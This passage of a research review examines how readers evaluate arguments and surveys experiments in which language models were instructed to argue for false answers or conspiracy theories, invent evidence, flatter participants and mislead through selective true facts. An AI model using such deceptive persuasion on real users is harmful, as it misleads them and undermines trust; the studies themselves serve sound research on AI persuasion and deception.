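Other studies that chose arguments by independent criteria had more encouraging results. Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens (2012), in *Arguing about desirable consequences*, asked 235 people with no training in argumentation to rate 30 claims. Each claim came with an argument from analogy, authority or consequences, and the researchers altered some of the arguments to break a rule for that type. One rule, for example, is that an analogy should compare things that are alike in the relevant respects. For most of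 the rules, though not all, people accepted a claim less readily when its argument broke the rule. The charge of circularity does not apply to this study, because the researchers used the rules, not readers' reactions, to decide which arguments were weak.

People can also explain many of their judgments. In *Laypeople’s Evaluation of Arguments*, Schellens, Šorm and colleagues (2017) interviewed 108 untrained people about what made arguments strong or weak. All 24 who considered arguments from authority mentioned expertise. One rejected an argument that cited famous footballers in support of nuclear energy, because they were known for football. Of the 20 people who considered arguments from cause to effect, 19 asked whether the cause was enough to produce the effect. Only 9 of the 20 who considered arguments from example mentioned the number of examples.

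Participants compared several arguments side by side and knew they would have to justify their ranking, which made flaws easier to notice than in ordinary reading. In related experiments that Schellens and colleagues summarise, citing a source without the right expertise did not always make people less likely to accept a claim. The researchers suggest that the difference in expertise may have been too subtle. People may also know the right question to ask but not always ask it when reading normally.

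These criteria work best when the flaw is visible in the text. For example, a reader can see that a footballer is not a nuclear physicist. But a language model can attribute the same claim to a nonexistent professor, or add three invented examples, and the argument will meet the criteria without being any better. The LoFa dataset contains one such invention, the "Granite Analysis Project".

### Why people may judge other people's arguments better than their own

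Chaiken treats scrutiny as an effort that people often avoid, whereas Dan Sperber and his colleagues start from the risk of being misled. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), they argue that people could not safely rely on communication as much as they do without ways to guard against error and deception. People assess whether the speaker is competent and honest, and they assess the content mainly by checking whether it fits what they already believe. They therefore resist claims that contradict their firm beliefs but may accept plausible falsehoods.

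Speakers can use arguments to overcome this resistance. A listener who doesn't trust the speaker enough to accept a claim may still accept it after seeing that it follows from things the listener already believes. Hugo Mercier and Sperber built their argumentative theory of reasoning on this idea in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011). They propose that reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that convince others and to evaluate other people's arguments. On this view, it makes sense for people to be lazy about their own arguments, because they can offer the first reason that comes to mind and improve it if someone objects. This is also why the theory predicts that people will reason better in groups. People should be more demanding when they judge someone else's argument, because accepting a bad one can harm them.

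Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues tested this prediction in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then evaluated answers and arguments that the researchers said came from other people. In one case, the researchers secretly gave participants their own earlier answer and argument. Some participants noticed, but more than half of those who did not rejected their own argument.

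When participants judged their own arguments but thought someone else had written them, they rejected the arguments more often if the answer was wrong than if it was right. They had therefore become better at telling good arguments from bad ones, not just stricter about all of them.

An argument from a chatbot is also not the reader's own, so the theory predicts that people will examine it more critically than their own reasoning, particularly if they disagree with its conclusion. They have less reason to do so if they already agree. The reasoning problems in Trouche and colleagues' study were unusually favourable to readers, because they contained everything needed to find the right answer. The result therefore supports the view that people can detect bad inferences in other people's arguments, but it gives little reason to think that they can detect a false statement about an unfamiliar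 drug or a distant country.

### Fallacies as weak evidence

The Bayesian account of fallacies, which Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford developed in the 2000s, is mainly a theory of how much an argument should persuade. It treats an argument as evidence and measures its strength by how much it should change someone's belief. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, compares the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't with the argument that a drug is safe because clinical trials found no side effects. Both are arguments from ignorance, which infer something from a lack of evidence to the contrary, and neither is logically valid. But people often reasonably rely on arguments like the one about the drug, so the form alone can't explain what is wrong with the one about ghosts.

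According to Hahn, the difference is in how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Thorough trials would probably have found side effects if the drug had them, so finding none is evidence that it has none. Nobody would have disproved the existence of ghosts whether or not there were any, so the lack of disproof is not evidence that they exist.

Take the argument "No test found the drug toxic, so it is safe." Suppose a reader initially thinks that the drug is equally likely to be safe or toxic, and that a safe drug would get a clean result 90% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the belief that the reader should hold after learning of the clean result:

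P(safe | clean) = P(clean | safe) × P(safe) / [P(clean | safe) × P(safe) + P(clean | toxic) × P(toxic)]

The same argument, in the same words, can justify different degrees of belief that a drug is safe. If a toxic drug would pass the tests 10% of the time, the reader's belief should rise from 0.50 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90. If a toxic drug would pass half the time, it should rise only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25), or about 0.64. If nobody ran any tests, "no test found the drug toxic" would be true of safe and toxic drugs alike, so the reader's belief should stay at 0.50.

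The starting belief matters too. A reader who initially gave the drug a 10% chance of being safe should move to 50% after a clean result from the more reliable test. Weak evidence can add up. Each clean result from the poor test multiplies the odds that the drug is safe by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so four independent clean results would raise a belief of 50% to about 91%. But four paragraphs describing the same result in different words should have no more effect than one.

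The same calculation applies to the person or machine reporting the evidence. If a model has instructions to defend the drug and would report clean tests whether or not any took place, its report is not diagnostic. A reader who knows this should stay at 0.50, but one who assumes that the report is true and the tests are reliable will move to 0.90 without a mistake in reasoning. Hahn makes a similar point about authorities, whose word is good evidence only if they are more likely to assert something when it is true than when it is false.

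The theory has an important weakness as a description of how people read. People can reasonably start with different probabilities, so researchers who don't measure these beforehand can make almost any response look rational. Hahn also acknowledges that probability theory, like logic, cannot establish whether the premises are true. Readers can use it to work out which question to ask, in this case how often a toxic drug would pass the test, but they still have to find the answer.

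### When readers cannot check the premises

The predictions in the table extend each theory to a reader who doesn't know the relevant facts and is reading a fluent argument that seems well reasoned but depends on a false premise.

| Theory | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Elaboration likelihood model | Motivation is not enough without knowledge. The reader relies more on cues such as apparent expertise, and the argument persuades about as well as a sound one with the same cues. |
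| Heuristic-systematic model | The reader also relies on cues. If the reader trusts the source, careful reading may make an ambiguous argument seem better than it is. |
| Epistemic vigilance and the argumentative theory | The reader can still notice contradictions and bad inferences, but tends to accept a false premise that fits what they already believe. |
| Bayesian account | The reader should change their mind only as far as the source's reliability justifies. A reader who overestimates it will be too confident, even if the rest of their reasoning is correct. |

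## When the right answer is known, do AI arguments for it persuade more?

Researchers have tested these predictions on questions with known answers, and found that arguments for the right answer persuade more under some conditions but not others. When people are confident in their answer, they are harder to talk out of a right answer than out of a wrong one they hold with equal confidence. When people are unsure, as those who consult a chatbot often are, they follow the model about equally often whether it argues for the right answer or the wrong one.

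### An adviser with a track record

Jones and colleagues chose 30 questions that people tend to get wrong, half of them about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. Each had two possible answers. One was whether a helium balloon in a car moves forwards or backwards, relative to the car, when the car speeds up. (It moves forwards, because the heavier air around it shifts to the back.) In a trial run, 90 students got 47% of the questions right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

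Participants answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in short text chats and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5. In the first four chats, it took the participant's side twice and the opposite side twice. A "helpful" adviser defended the right answer in all four chats, a "mixed" adviser in two, and an "unhelpful" adviser in none. In the fifth chat, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the main measure was how often participants switched to its answer.

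In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after every chat. They had been especially unsure about the fifth question, with an average confidence of 21%. On that question, the adviser persuaded 79% of them, about twice the share the researchers expected to switch by chance. It succeeded 82% of the time when arguing for a false answer and 76% when arguing for a true one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The advice did not improve the students' accuracy on the question, which was 51% before the chat and 47% after it.

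The adviser persuaded more students when it had a better record. It persuaded 95% if it had been right all four times and 80% if it had been right twice. Of the students who had just seen it fail four times in a row, 61% still took its word over their own. In a survey afterwards, these students rated it as unreliable, but thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them.

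The second experiment repeated the procedure with 128 students who never learned the right answers. The adviser's record now made no difference: helpful advisers persuaded 90%, mixed advisers 88% and unhelpful advisers 89%. When students rated how often the adviser said incorrect things, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the helpful one 3.0 and the other two 4.0, but this suspicion didn't change their answers. Outside a laboratory, someone who asks a chatbot about a career move or a historical dispute may wait years to learn whether the advice was right, or never find out.

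In both experiments, the first chat gave a different result. It dealt with a question on which the student was very confident, and the adviser had no track record yet. When the adviser disagreed with the student in this chat, it persuaded 84% of students if its answer was true and 57% if it was false. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the finding is tentative and needs a better test.

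The third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion much harder. The fifth question was now the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always defended the wrong answer. Half of the students had no chats and saw only a one-line hint from "The LLM Assistant" saying that a wrong answer was correct. The hint persuaded 17% of students and the chat 42%, when only about 3% would have switched by chance. Because the hint and the chat promoted the same kind of false answer, more than half of the chat's success probably came from the arguments or from the rapport that the model built up.

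This experiment also assigned feedback at random and confirmed that it mattered. In chats with feedback, helpful advisers persuaded 67% of students and unhelpful ones persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The first four chats provided more evidence of a truth advantage. Among students who received no feedback, the adviser persuaded 81% when it disagreed and was right, and 48% when it disagreed and was wrong. For bare hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. Something in the longer exchange must have helped students with right answers resist false advice, perhaps a flaw in the explanation that they could recognise. If they had simply held on to their answers more tightly, they would have resisted false hints better too. However, the gap was small in the first chat (65% against 59%) and grew later, unlike in the second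 experiment, and the researchers don't have a clear explanation for this.

### Human advisers

The fourth experiment was a planned test of the truth advantage on questions people were confident about. The decision-makers were 263 adults from an online panel, whose confidence averaged 90% before the fifth chat. Some talked to GPT-5 and others to another participant, who was told to defend an assigned answer. Everyone learned the right answer after each chat.

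Overall, advisers were more persuasive when they defended true answers. Human advisers persuaded 65% of people in the fifth chat when they defended the truth and 33% when they defended a falsehood. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The gap between true and false answers did not differ significantly between the human advisers and GPT-5, so these results don't show that models hide falsehoods better than people do.

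Human advisers seem to have had particular trouble defending false answers they didn't believe. When the assigned answer was the one they had first given themselves, they persuaded 56% of people if it was true and 43% if it was false. When they had to argue against their own answer, they persuaded 74% if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. A model that can argue equally fluently for either side would not have this trouble.

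The human advisers also made false statements in 35% of their chats when defending the right answer, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One supported the right answer about the balloon by claiming that helium makes it "defy gravity". Anyone persuaded by this claim still counts towards the truth advantage.

### How much depends on confidence

Jones and colleagues then pooled the chats in which the adviser disagreed and participants could not tell from its record whether it was right this time. These were every participant's first chat and the fifth chats from every experiment except the third.

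| Adviser and chat | Average confidence beforehand | Persuaded by a true answer | Persuaded by a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM, first chat | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| LLM, fifth chat | 47% | 81% | 78% |
| Human, first chat | 86% | 51% | 43% |
| Human, fifth chat | 89% | 65% | 33% |

In the LLM chats, the truth advantage grew with people's confidence in their first answer. In a statistical model fitted to the data, it was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Nearly all of the increase came from people whose first answer was right. Their predicted chance of being persuaded fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence, while for people who were wrong it fell only from 83% to 77%. The advantage therefore existed because some people who knew the answer refused to give it up, not because true answers were unusually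 convincing.

This protection covers only a small share of cases. Participants gave 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong, so people can't rely on feeling sure as a sign that they are in the protected group.

The design also makes the cause of the advantage hard to identify. An adviser who always disagrees argues for the right answer only to people who are wrong, and for a wrong answer only to people who are right. These groups may differ in what they know about the subject, so the advantage could reflect their knowledge as much as the quality of the arguments.

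The models also sometimes conceded, which complicates the results. They did so in 8% of the chats in which they defended a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended a true one. Almost half of all concessions came from a single puzzle about when a jar is half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10. The answer is day 9, and GPT-4.5 conceded 54% of the time when it had to argue for day 5. Excluding all concessions from the pooled data made the overall truth advantage narrowly non-significant (p = 0.053), but strengthened the link with confidence. Excluding them may be unfair to the participants, though, since some models probably conceded because the participant had found the flaw.

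When human advisers argued for the true answer, they persuaded 57% of people on questions the advisers had first got wrong themselves, and 55% on questions they had got right. A true answer can therefore persuade people even if its advocate didn't believe it at first, which is some evidence that the truth advantage is more than an advantage for a model's default answer.

The transcripts help explain how often the false side won. The researchers had another LLM label the chats, and it found false statements in 94% of those where a model defended a false answer and 7% of those where it defended a true one. Models used calculations and scientific principles more often when defending true answers. When defending false ones, they more often began by saying that the participant's view was understandable. Models were more persuasive when their opening message flattered the participant, but the researchers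 didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, which is consistent with the elaboration likelihood model.

### A quiz with money at stake

The students in those experiments lost nothing by giving a wrong answer, but Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for right answers on a ten-question quiz of trivia, illusions and forecasts. Of the 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader defended the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers with a partner knew that it might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not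 be helpful".

Quiz takers agreed with Claude 89% of the time when it defended the right answer and 46% of the time when it defended the wrong one. Most of this gap would exist without any persuasion. People who worked alone got 70% of the answers right, so their answers would have matched Claude's 70% of the time when it was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong.

The table therefore compares accuracy with that of people who worked alone. The last two columns are rough estimates from the reported averages, dividing the gain by the share of answers that people working alone got wrong, and the loss by the share they got right. This assumes that few people switched away from the answer the advice supported.

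| Persuader | Accuracy alone | With true advice | With false advice | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 26% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 41% | 22% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 34% | 23% |

Claude's true advice corrected wrong answers at about twice the rate that its false advice spoiled right ones, which is a truth advantage. The raw figures seem to show the opposite, because true advice raised accuracy by 12 percentage points while false advice lowered it by 15. But at 70% accuracy, there are only 30 points to gain and 70 to lose, a limitation that Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

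The exact size of the truth advantage is uncertain because two of the reported figures for Claude disagree. With two options, the rate of following true advice should equal the rate of answering correctly, but the reported rates are 89% and 82%. If 89% is right, the advantage is larger than the 82% figure implies.

The figures for DeepSeek v3 come from a second experiment, in which questions about finance and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasts. This experiment had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with those from the first experiment, using only the trivia and illusion questions. People followed DeepSeek's false advice more often than the humans' (35% against 28%), but they did not follow its true advice more often. The researchers did not randomly assign participants to the two experiments, so this comparison is weaker than the one between Claude and humans.

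Claude was also more persuasive than the paid humans for both true and false answers. Its messages in each chat contained about 70 words on average, compared with 14 for humans, and it used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more. These words statistically accounted for part of Claude's lead, but nobody varied them experimentally, so they may only be a marker of some other feature of its style.

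With each question, quiz takers followed Claude's false advice about 1.6 percentage points less, but they followed its true advice about as readily at the end of the quiz as at the start. After staying at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they then followed Claude 61% of the time, compared with 73% otherwise. Some of this difference may arise because people who had this experience differed from those who didn't, but it suggests that people trust an adviser less after catching it in an error.

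Jones and colleagues found no such learning among people who received no feedback. One likely reason for the difference is that the quiz questions were easier, so people could more often tell when the adviser was wrong. Someone who gets only half of the questions right, and is often sure of the wrong answer, is much less able to notice an adviser's mistakes.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

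Comparing people who start out right with people who start out wrong makes a truth advantage hard to interpret. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by studying undecided people. Its four experiments included 3,996 American adults, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had to rate their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100 to take part. Each experiment randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory, so both groups began with similar beliefs and similar room to change them. An AI fact-checker rated 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true, so the case against a theory was nearly always the true side.

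In all but the third experiment, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The table shows the average movement in the intended direction, in points on the belief scale, and the share of the model's claims that were false when it argued for the theory.

| Model | Belief gained when arguing for | Belief lost when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
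| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was not significantly more persuasive on average when it argued for the true side, and the standard safeguards made hardly any difference. One participant's belief in the theory that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence for it.

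Arguments against the theories did produce more very large changes. In the first experiment, they moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguments for the theories moved 7% that far. Arguments for a theory were more likely to produce small shifts, as though they had persuaded people that it might have some truth to it. The two averages were almost the same, so reporting only averages would have hidden this difference. The researchers noticed it after seeing the data, but found it again in the fourth experiment.

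People in the first experiment also rated the strength of the model's arguments from 1 to 5, giving the case for a conspiracy theory 4.1 and the case against it 3.8. But across all four of the paper's experiments, a combined score for argument strength, informativeness and other qualities favoured the model arguing against the theories. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether such ratings are a good way to judge AI answers.

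In the first experiment, a correction easily reversed people's new beliefs. Those who had heard the case for a theory learned that the AI might have used false information, then had a second chat in which GPT-4o rebutted the earlier claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it started. The person worried about chemtrails, who was in the second experiment, ended at 10. These corrections came right after the false arguments and addressed them one by one, which rarely happens in everyday life.

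### Belief compared with public statements

The fourth experiment tested whether people would pass on what they had heard. Participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the chat, and rated how likely they would be to share each one. For ethical reasons, Costello and colleagues didn't ask them to publish anything.

The case against a theory cut the share of people who would post in favour of it by 24 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22. The case for a theory had a much smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 each raised the share who would post in favour by about 9 points, and Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 4, but none of these increases was statistically significant. In chats where the model had followed its instructions, the effect on posts was about three times as large for the true side as for the false one.

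This difference appeared even among people whose private belief had not moved in the model's direction. The researchers suggest that people are more careful with statements that could damage their reputation. A person might find a theory more plausible after a chat and still be unwilling to defend it in front of others. The results are based on what people said they would share, so they are less certain than evidence from real posts.

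### When the right answer is only the more plausible one

Many everyday questions have a best answer that can't be proved correct. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, took 100 multiple-choice questions from two common-sense tests, one about social situations and one about general matters, and used the official right answer and one wrong answer from each question. GPT-4o wrote a short argument for each answer and another against it. Five people then rated each answer's plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading one or both arguments. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers.

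| Arguments shown | Right answer, social | Wrong answer, social | Right answer, general | Wrong answer, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| For the answer | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Against the answer | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Both | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 |

People rated wrong answers as more plausible when they came with supporting arguments, but rated right answers as less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that people don't expect anyone to argue for something obvious, so they may take an argument that an answer is "plausible" to mean that it is no more than plausible. Other explanations are possible, because right answers' ratings had little room to rise and different people rated the answers with and without arguments.

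Every kind of argument narrowed the gap between people's ratings of right and wrong answers, so the arguments didn't help them tell better answers from worse ones. On the social questions, people rated right answers about 1.8 points higher than wrong ones without arguments, and about 1 point higher with both arguments.

The change may not be a mistake, though. One question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the official answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o objected that people in many households share a bedroom. Some do, and a reader who had not thought of that could reasonably lower their rating a little. "Right" here means only more plausible than the alternatives, so there is no reference answer for how much the rating should fall.

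### Why the results differ

Prior confidence explains much of the difference between these experiments. When the model could lie, people who had no firm view, such as Costello and colleagues' undecided participants and the students in Jones and colleagues' early experiments, moved about equally far towards true and false conclusions. Arguments for true conclusions persuaded more than arguments for false ones among people who were confident of a right answer, and in the quiz, where people working alone got 70% right.

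Confidence probably matters because it often comes with knowledge that people can use to check an argument. The sourdough puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it. Anyone who sees that the jar must be half full one day before it is full can reject every argument for day 5, however fluent. But a reader told about a secret government document cannot find out in a short chat whether it exists. This fits what theories of epistemic vigilance predict about plausible false premises. None of these experiments varied how easy the claims were to check while keeping confidence the same, so this explanation is untested.

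How researchers measure persuasion can also create or hide an advantage. Suppose one person's belief in the false answer to a two-choice question rises from 45% to 55%, and another's rises from 10% to 45%. Only the first has switched answers, although the second has moved more than three times as far. A false argument that slightly moves many undecided people will therefore look much more persuasive if researchers count switches than if they measure average movement. The results for conspiracy theories also depended on the measure. The true side had no advantage in average belief but a clear one in large changes and in mock posts.

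Finally, the results depend on whether the model is allowed to lie and will do so. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, instead of allowing it to invent evidence. It became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but remained about as good at arguing against them. In 15% of the chats where it was told to promote a theory, it didn't try to, and belief in those chats fell by 14 points on average. When it did try, its effect was only 64% as large as the standard model's had been when free to lie. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory because they recruited participants separately for each experiment and did not preregister the third.

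GPT-5.2 behaved similarly in the fourth experiment without any such instruction. It promoted the theory in only 21% of the chats where it was told to and argued against it in most of the rest, so belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Here the truth advantage came from the model's training, not from readers' skill. The other three models mostly followed the same instruction to promote the theory.

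Telling a model to be accurate doesn't entirely remove the problem, because true statements can also mislead. Under that instruction, GPT-4o still chose suggestive facts and left out their context, which raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. Models that are allowed to lie seldom use this method. Jones and colleagues found misleading statements without false ones in only 51 of 3,563 chats. The method may become more common if developers prevent outright lies. A fact-checker who examined each statement in such an argument separately would find nothing wrong, because the flaw is in its omissions or inferences.

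## Do readers notice fallacies, and does knowing the author is an AI change that?

Readers have to notice for themselves when an argument's conclusion doesn't follow. In experiments, people generally rate fallacious arguments lower than better ones, but how much lower depends on the wording, the type of fallacy and who they think wrote the argument. Telling people that an AI wrote an argument has had little effect on how well they tell good reasoning from bad.

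### Explanations that don't support their conclusion

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. Some saw only a verdict, "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The researchers had GPT-3 argue for either side by completing a sentence that began "This is true because" or "This is false because". Each participant received both honest and deceptive feedback.

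The table shows the average belief after feedback, calculated from the researchers' regression.

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Honest verdict with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Deceptive verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Deceptive verdict with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

After deceptive explanations, people rated false headlines as slightly more credible than true ones. Most of this effect came from the verdict alone, which moved ratings by 0.7 points on false headlines and 1.0 on true ones. The explanation added only about 0.25 in each case. In a parallel experiment with 610 people that used trivia statements, deceptive explanations had no significant effect beyond the verdict's.

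Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones, although one of the paper's tables labels these two figures differently. These differences are weak evidence that deceptive explanations are more persuasive, because people who already lean towards the right answer have more room to move away from it than towards it, as in Liu and colleagues' quiz.

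To study the reasoning itself, the researchers checked whether each explanation was valid, meaning that its verdict followed from the reasons given. One headline they use as an illustration falsely claims that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. A valid explanation might claim that vaccine factories emit more greenhouse gas than any other source. An invalid one might point out that making vaccines involves freeze-drying, which uses energy. The second claim is true but far too weak to support the headline.

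People believed false headlines less when the explanation was invalid (about 2.35) than when it was valid (2.58). Belief was 2.39 when they saw a deceptive verdict with no explanation, so they seem to have given the invalid explanation little weight but still followed the verdict that came with it. Invalidity made no detectable difference when GPT-3 argued that a true headline was false, or in the trivia experiment.

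A valid explanation for a wrong verdict must contain a false premise. The explanations that did best with false headlines therefore had their facts wrong, while those that did worse had a gap in their reasoning. The theory of epistemic vigilance predicts this result for readers who can check an inference but not a fact. But the evidence is weak, because the researchers used only 28 headlines, with one deceptive explanation each, and so compared valid and invalid explanations of different headlines.

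### Knowledge and reflection

Participants also rated how much they knew about each topic. People who claimed more knowledge believed false headlines less after three of the four kinds of feedback, but this link almost disappeared after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest that people who consider themselves knowledgeable may be more susceptible to such explanations, perhaps through overconfidence. Their regression supports a weaker conclusion, because these people did not believe the false headlines more than others did. Participants also rated their knowledge after reading the explanation, which may have made them feel better informed.

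The researchers also gave people three questions from the cognitive reflection test, which measures how well someone resists an obvious but incorrect answer. Scores had no significant effect on how far people followed deceptive feedback, with or without an explanation. People who said they trusted the AI were more easily misled by its verdicts than others were, but adding an explanation did not widen that gap.

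### Hiding a fallacy behind emotional language

*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* tested whether LLMs could make fallacies harder to spot by adding emotion. Four models rewrote 200 short arguments from the LOGIC dataset, covering five common types of fallacy, to produce 800 versions. They added a personal story or a mental image, or replaced neutral words with loaded ones. One original argued that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them as pets. A model added a sentence about the joy of watching them dart around the room, which left the appeal to popularity as weak as before.

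Three people with some higher education judged each argument. They chose one of the five fallacies or "none", and rated how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5. The researchers used the majority's choice. The share of arguments that people called fallacious fell from about 91% for the originals to 86% for the emotional versions, a relative drop of 5.5%. People had more trouble naming the right fallacy. Their macro F1, the score Ajjour and colleagues used to test models, fell from 0.56 to 0.48, a relative drop of 14.5%. The lowest score was 0.38, for arguments in which the model Qwen3-32B had inserted loaded words.

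However, the emotional versions were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals. Readers can apparently find an argument unconvincing without being able to say what is wrong with it. The arguments were also short textbook examples that were easy to dismiss, and 59% of all ratings were "not convincing at all". Annotators rated arguments about 0.9 standard deviations above average when they saw no fallacy in them, so readers who miss a fallacy may still be misled by it.

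Every argument in the study was fallacious, which makes the 91% hard to interpret. The annotators also knew they were looking for fallacies, and five of their six options named one. The fall to 86% could mean that emotion made flaws harder to see or made people less willing to object. Some of the rewrites may also have changed the argument. In a preliminary check, the models preserved the fallacious reasoning 89% of the time, and the researchers then dropped one rewriting method because it often altered the logic.

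The annotators also reported which emotion they felt most strongly. They were best at naming fallacies when they felt enjoyment (an F1 of 0.53) and worst when they felt sadness (0.34) or fear (0.28), compared with 0.44 when they felt nothing in particular. People often felt a different emotion from the one an argument was meant to evoke. The researchers could not assign these feelings at random, so the arguments that frightened people may have contained subtler fallacies.

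### Which fallacies people miss

In *Label Over Logic?*, a larger experiment by Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), 505 American adults received a brief introduction to fallacies and then rated the logic of 32 comments on news articles from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained one of eight fallacies. The comments came from the CoCoLoFa dataset, and each article appeared with a fallacious comment for some participants and a non-fallacious one for others, so differences between the articles can't explain why people rated one group of comments higher.

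People were most lenient towards hasty generalisations, which draw a conclusion from too few cases, and false dilemmas, which present two options as if they were the only ones. They were harshest on slippery slopes, which predict that a small step will set off an unlikely chain of events ending in disaster, and on appeals to what most people believe.

Hasty generalisation may be easy to miss because some generalisations from examples are reasonable, and the reader has to judge how many examples are enough. To notice a false dilemma, readers have to think of a possibility that the text leaves out. The implausible steps in a slippery slope, by contrast, are stated in the text.

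Circular arguments also seem hard to spot. The study of emotional language included equal numbers of five types of fallacy, but annotators chose "circular claim" least often and "false causality" most often. They must have missed many circular arguments or mistaken them for other types. A circular argument is valid, so a reader who looks for a gap between premise and conclusion won't find one.

People may often overlook faulty generalisations but find them unpersuasive once they notice them, which could explain why the two studies seem to disagree about this fallacy. In the study of emotional language, annotators had already noticed the fallacy in the arguments they labelled as faulty generalisations, which were the least convincing of all. Both rankings are tentative, because each of Nahar and colleagues' participants saw only two comments of each type and even trained annotators disagree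 about fallacy labels.

### What an author label does to judgments of logic

Nahar and colleagues mainly asked whether it matters who people think the author is. They randomly assigned participants to see one of four author labels or no label. Most participants saw a false label, because people had written all the comments with AI assistance. The table shows the average ratings.

| Label | Without a fallacy | With a fallacy | Gap |
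|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

The AI label did not make people better at telling the comments apart. People who saw it rated fallacious comments about the same as people who saw no label, and the small difference was not significant. The human label made people much worse at telling the comments apart, raising the average rating of fallacious comments by almost a full point. It barely changed the other ratings, which suggests that it did not simply make people more generous.

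Participants who thought a human was the main author also finished sooner, in roughly 25 minutes instead of 28. Nahar and colleagues take this as a sign that they relied more on the label and less on the text, as Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model would predict. These participants were just as confident in their ratings as people who saw the AI label, even though their judgment was worse.

The label "human with AI assistance" had nearly the same effect as "human", and "AI with human assistance" had nearly the same effect as "AI". Participants generally took the first to mean that a person had the ideas and an AI polished them, and the second to mean the reverse. A platform that had to disclose AI involvement could therefore make weak reasoning look better by naming the human first.

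Three LLMs rated the same comments, and the labels hardly affected their ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the three at telling the comments apart, had a rating gap of about 1.3 both with no label and with the human label. People did slightly better than Gemini without a label and far worse when told that a human wrote the comments. The models were most lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition, so they might catch some fallacies that people miss and miss some that people catch.

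These effects are very large for a few words about authorship, and other researchers should try to reproduce them. The comments were short and deliberately uncontroversial, and half were fallacious, which is probably a higher share than readers usually see.

### Does an AI label make arguments less persuasive?

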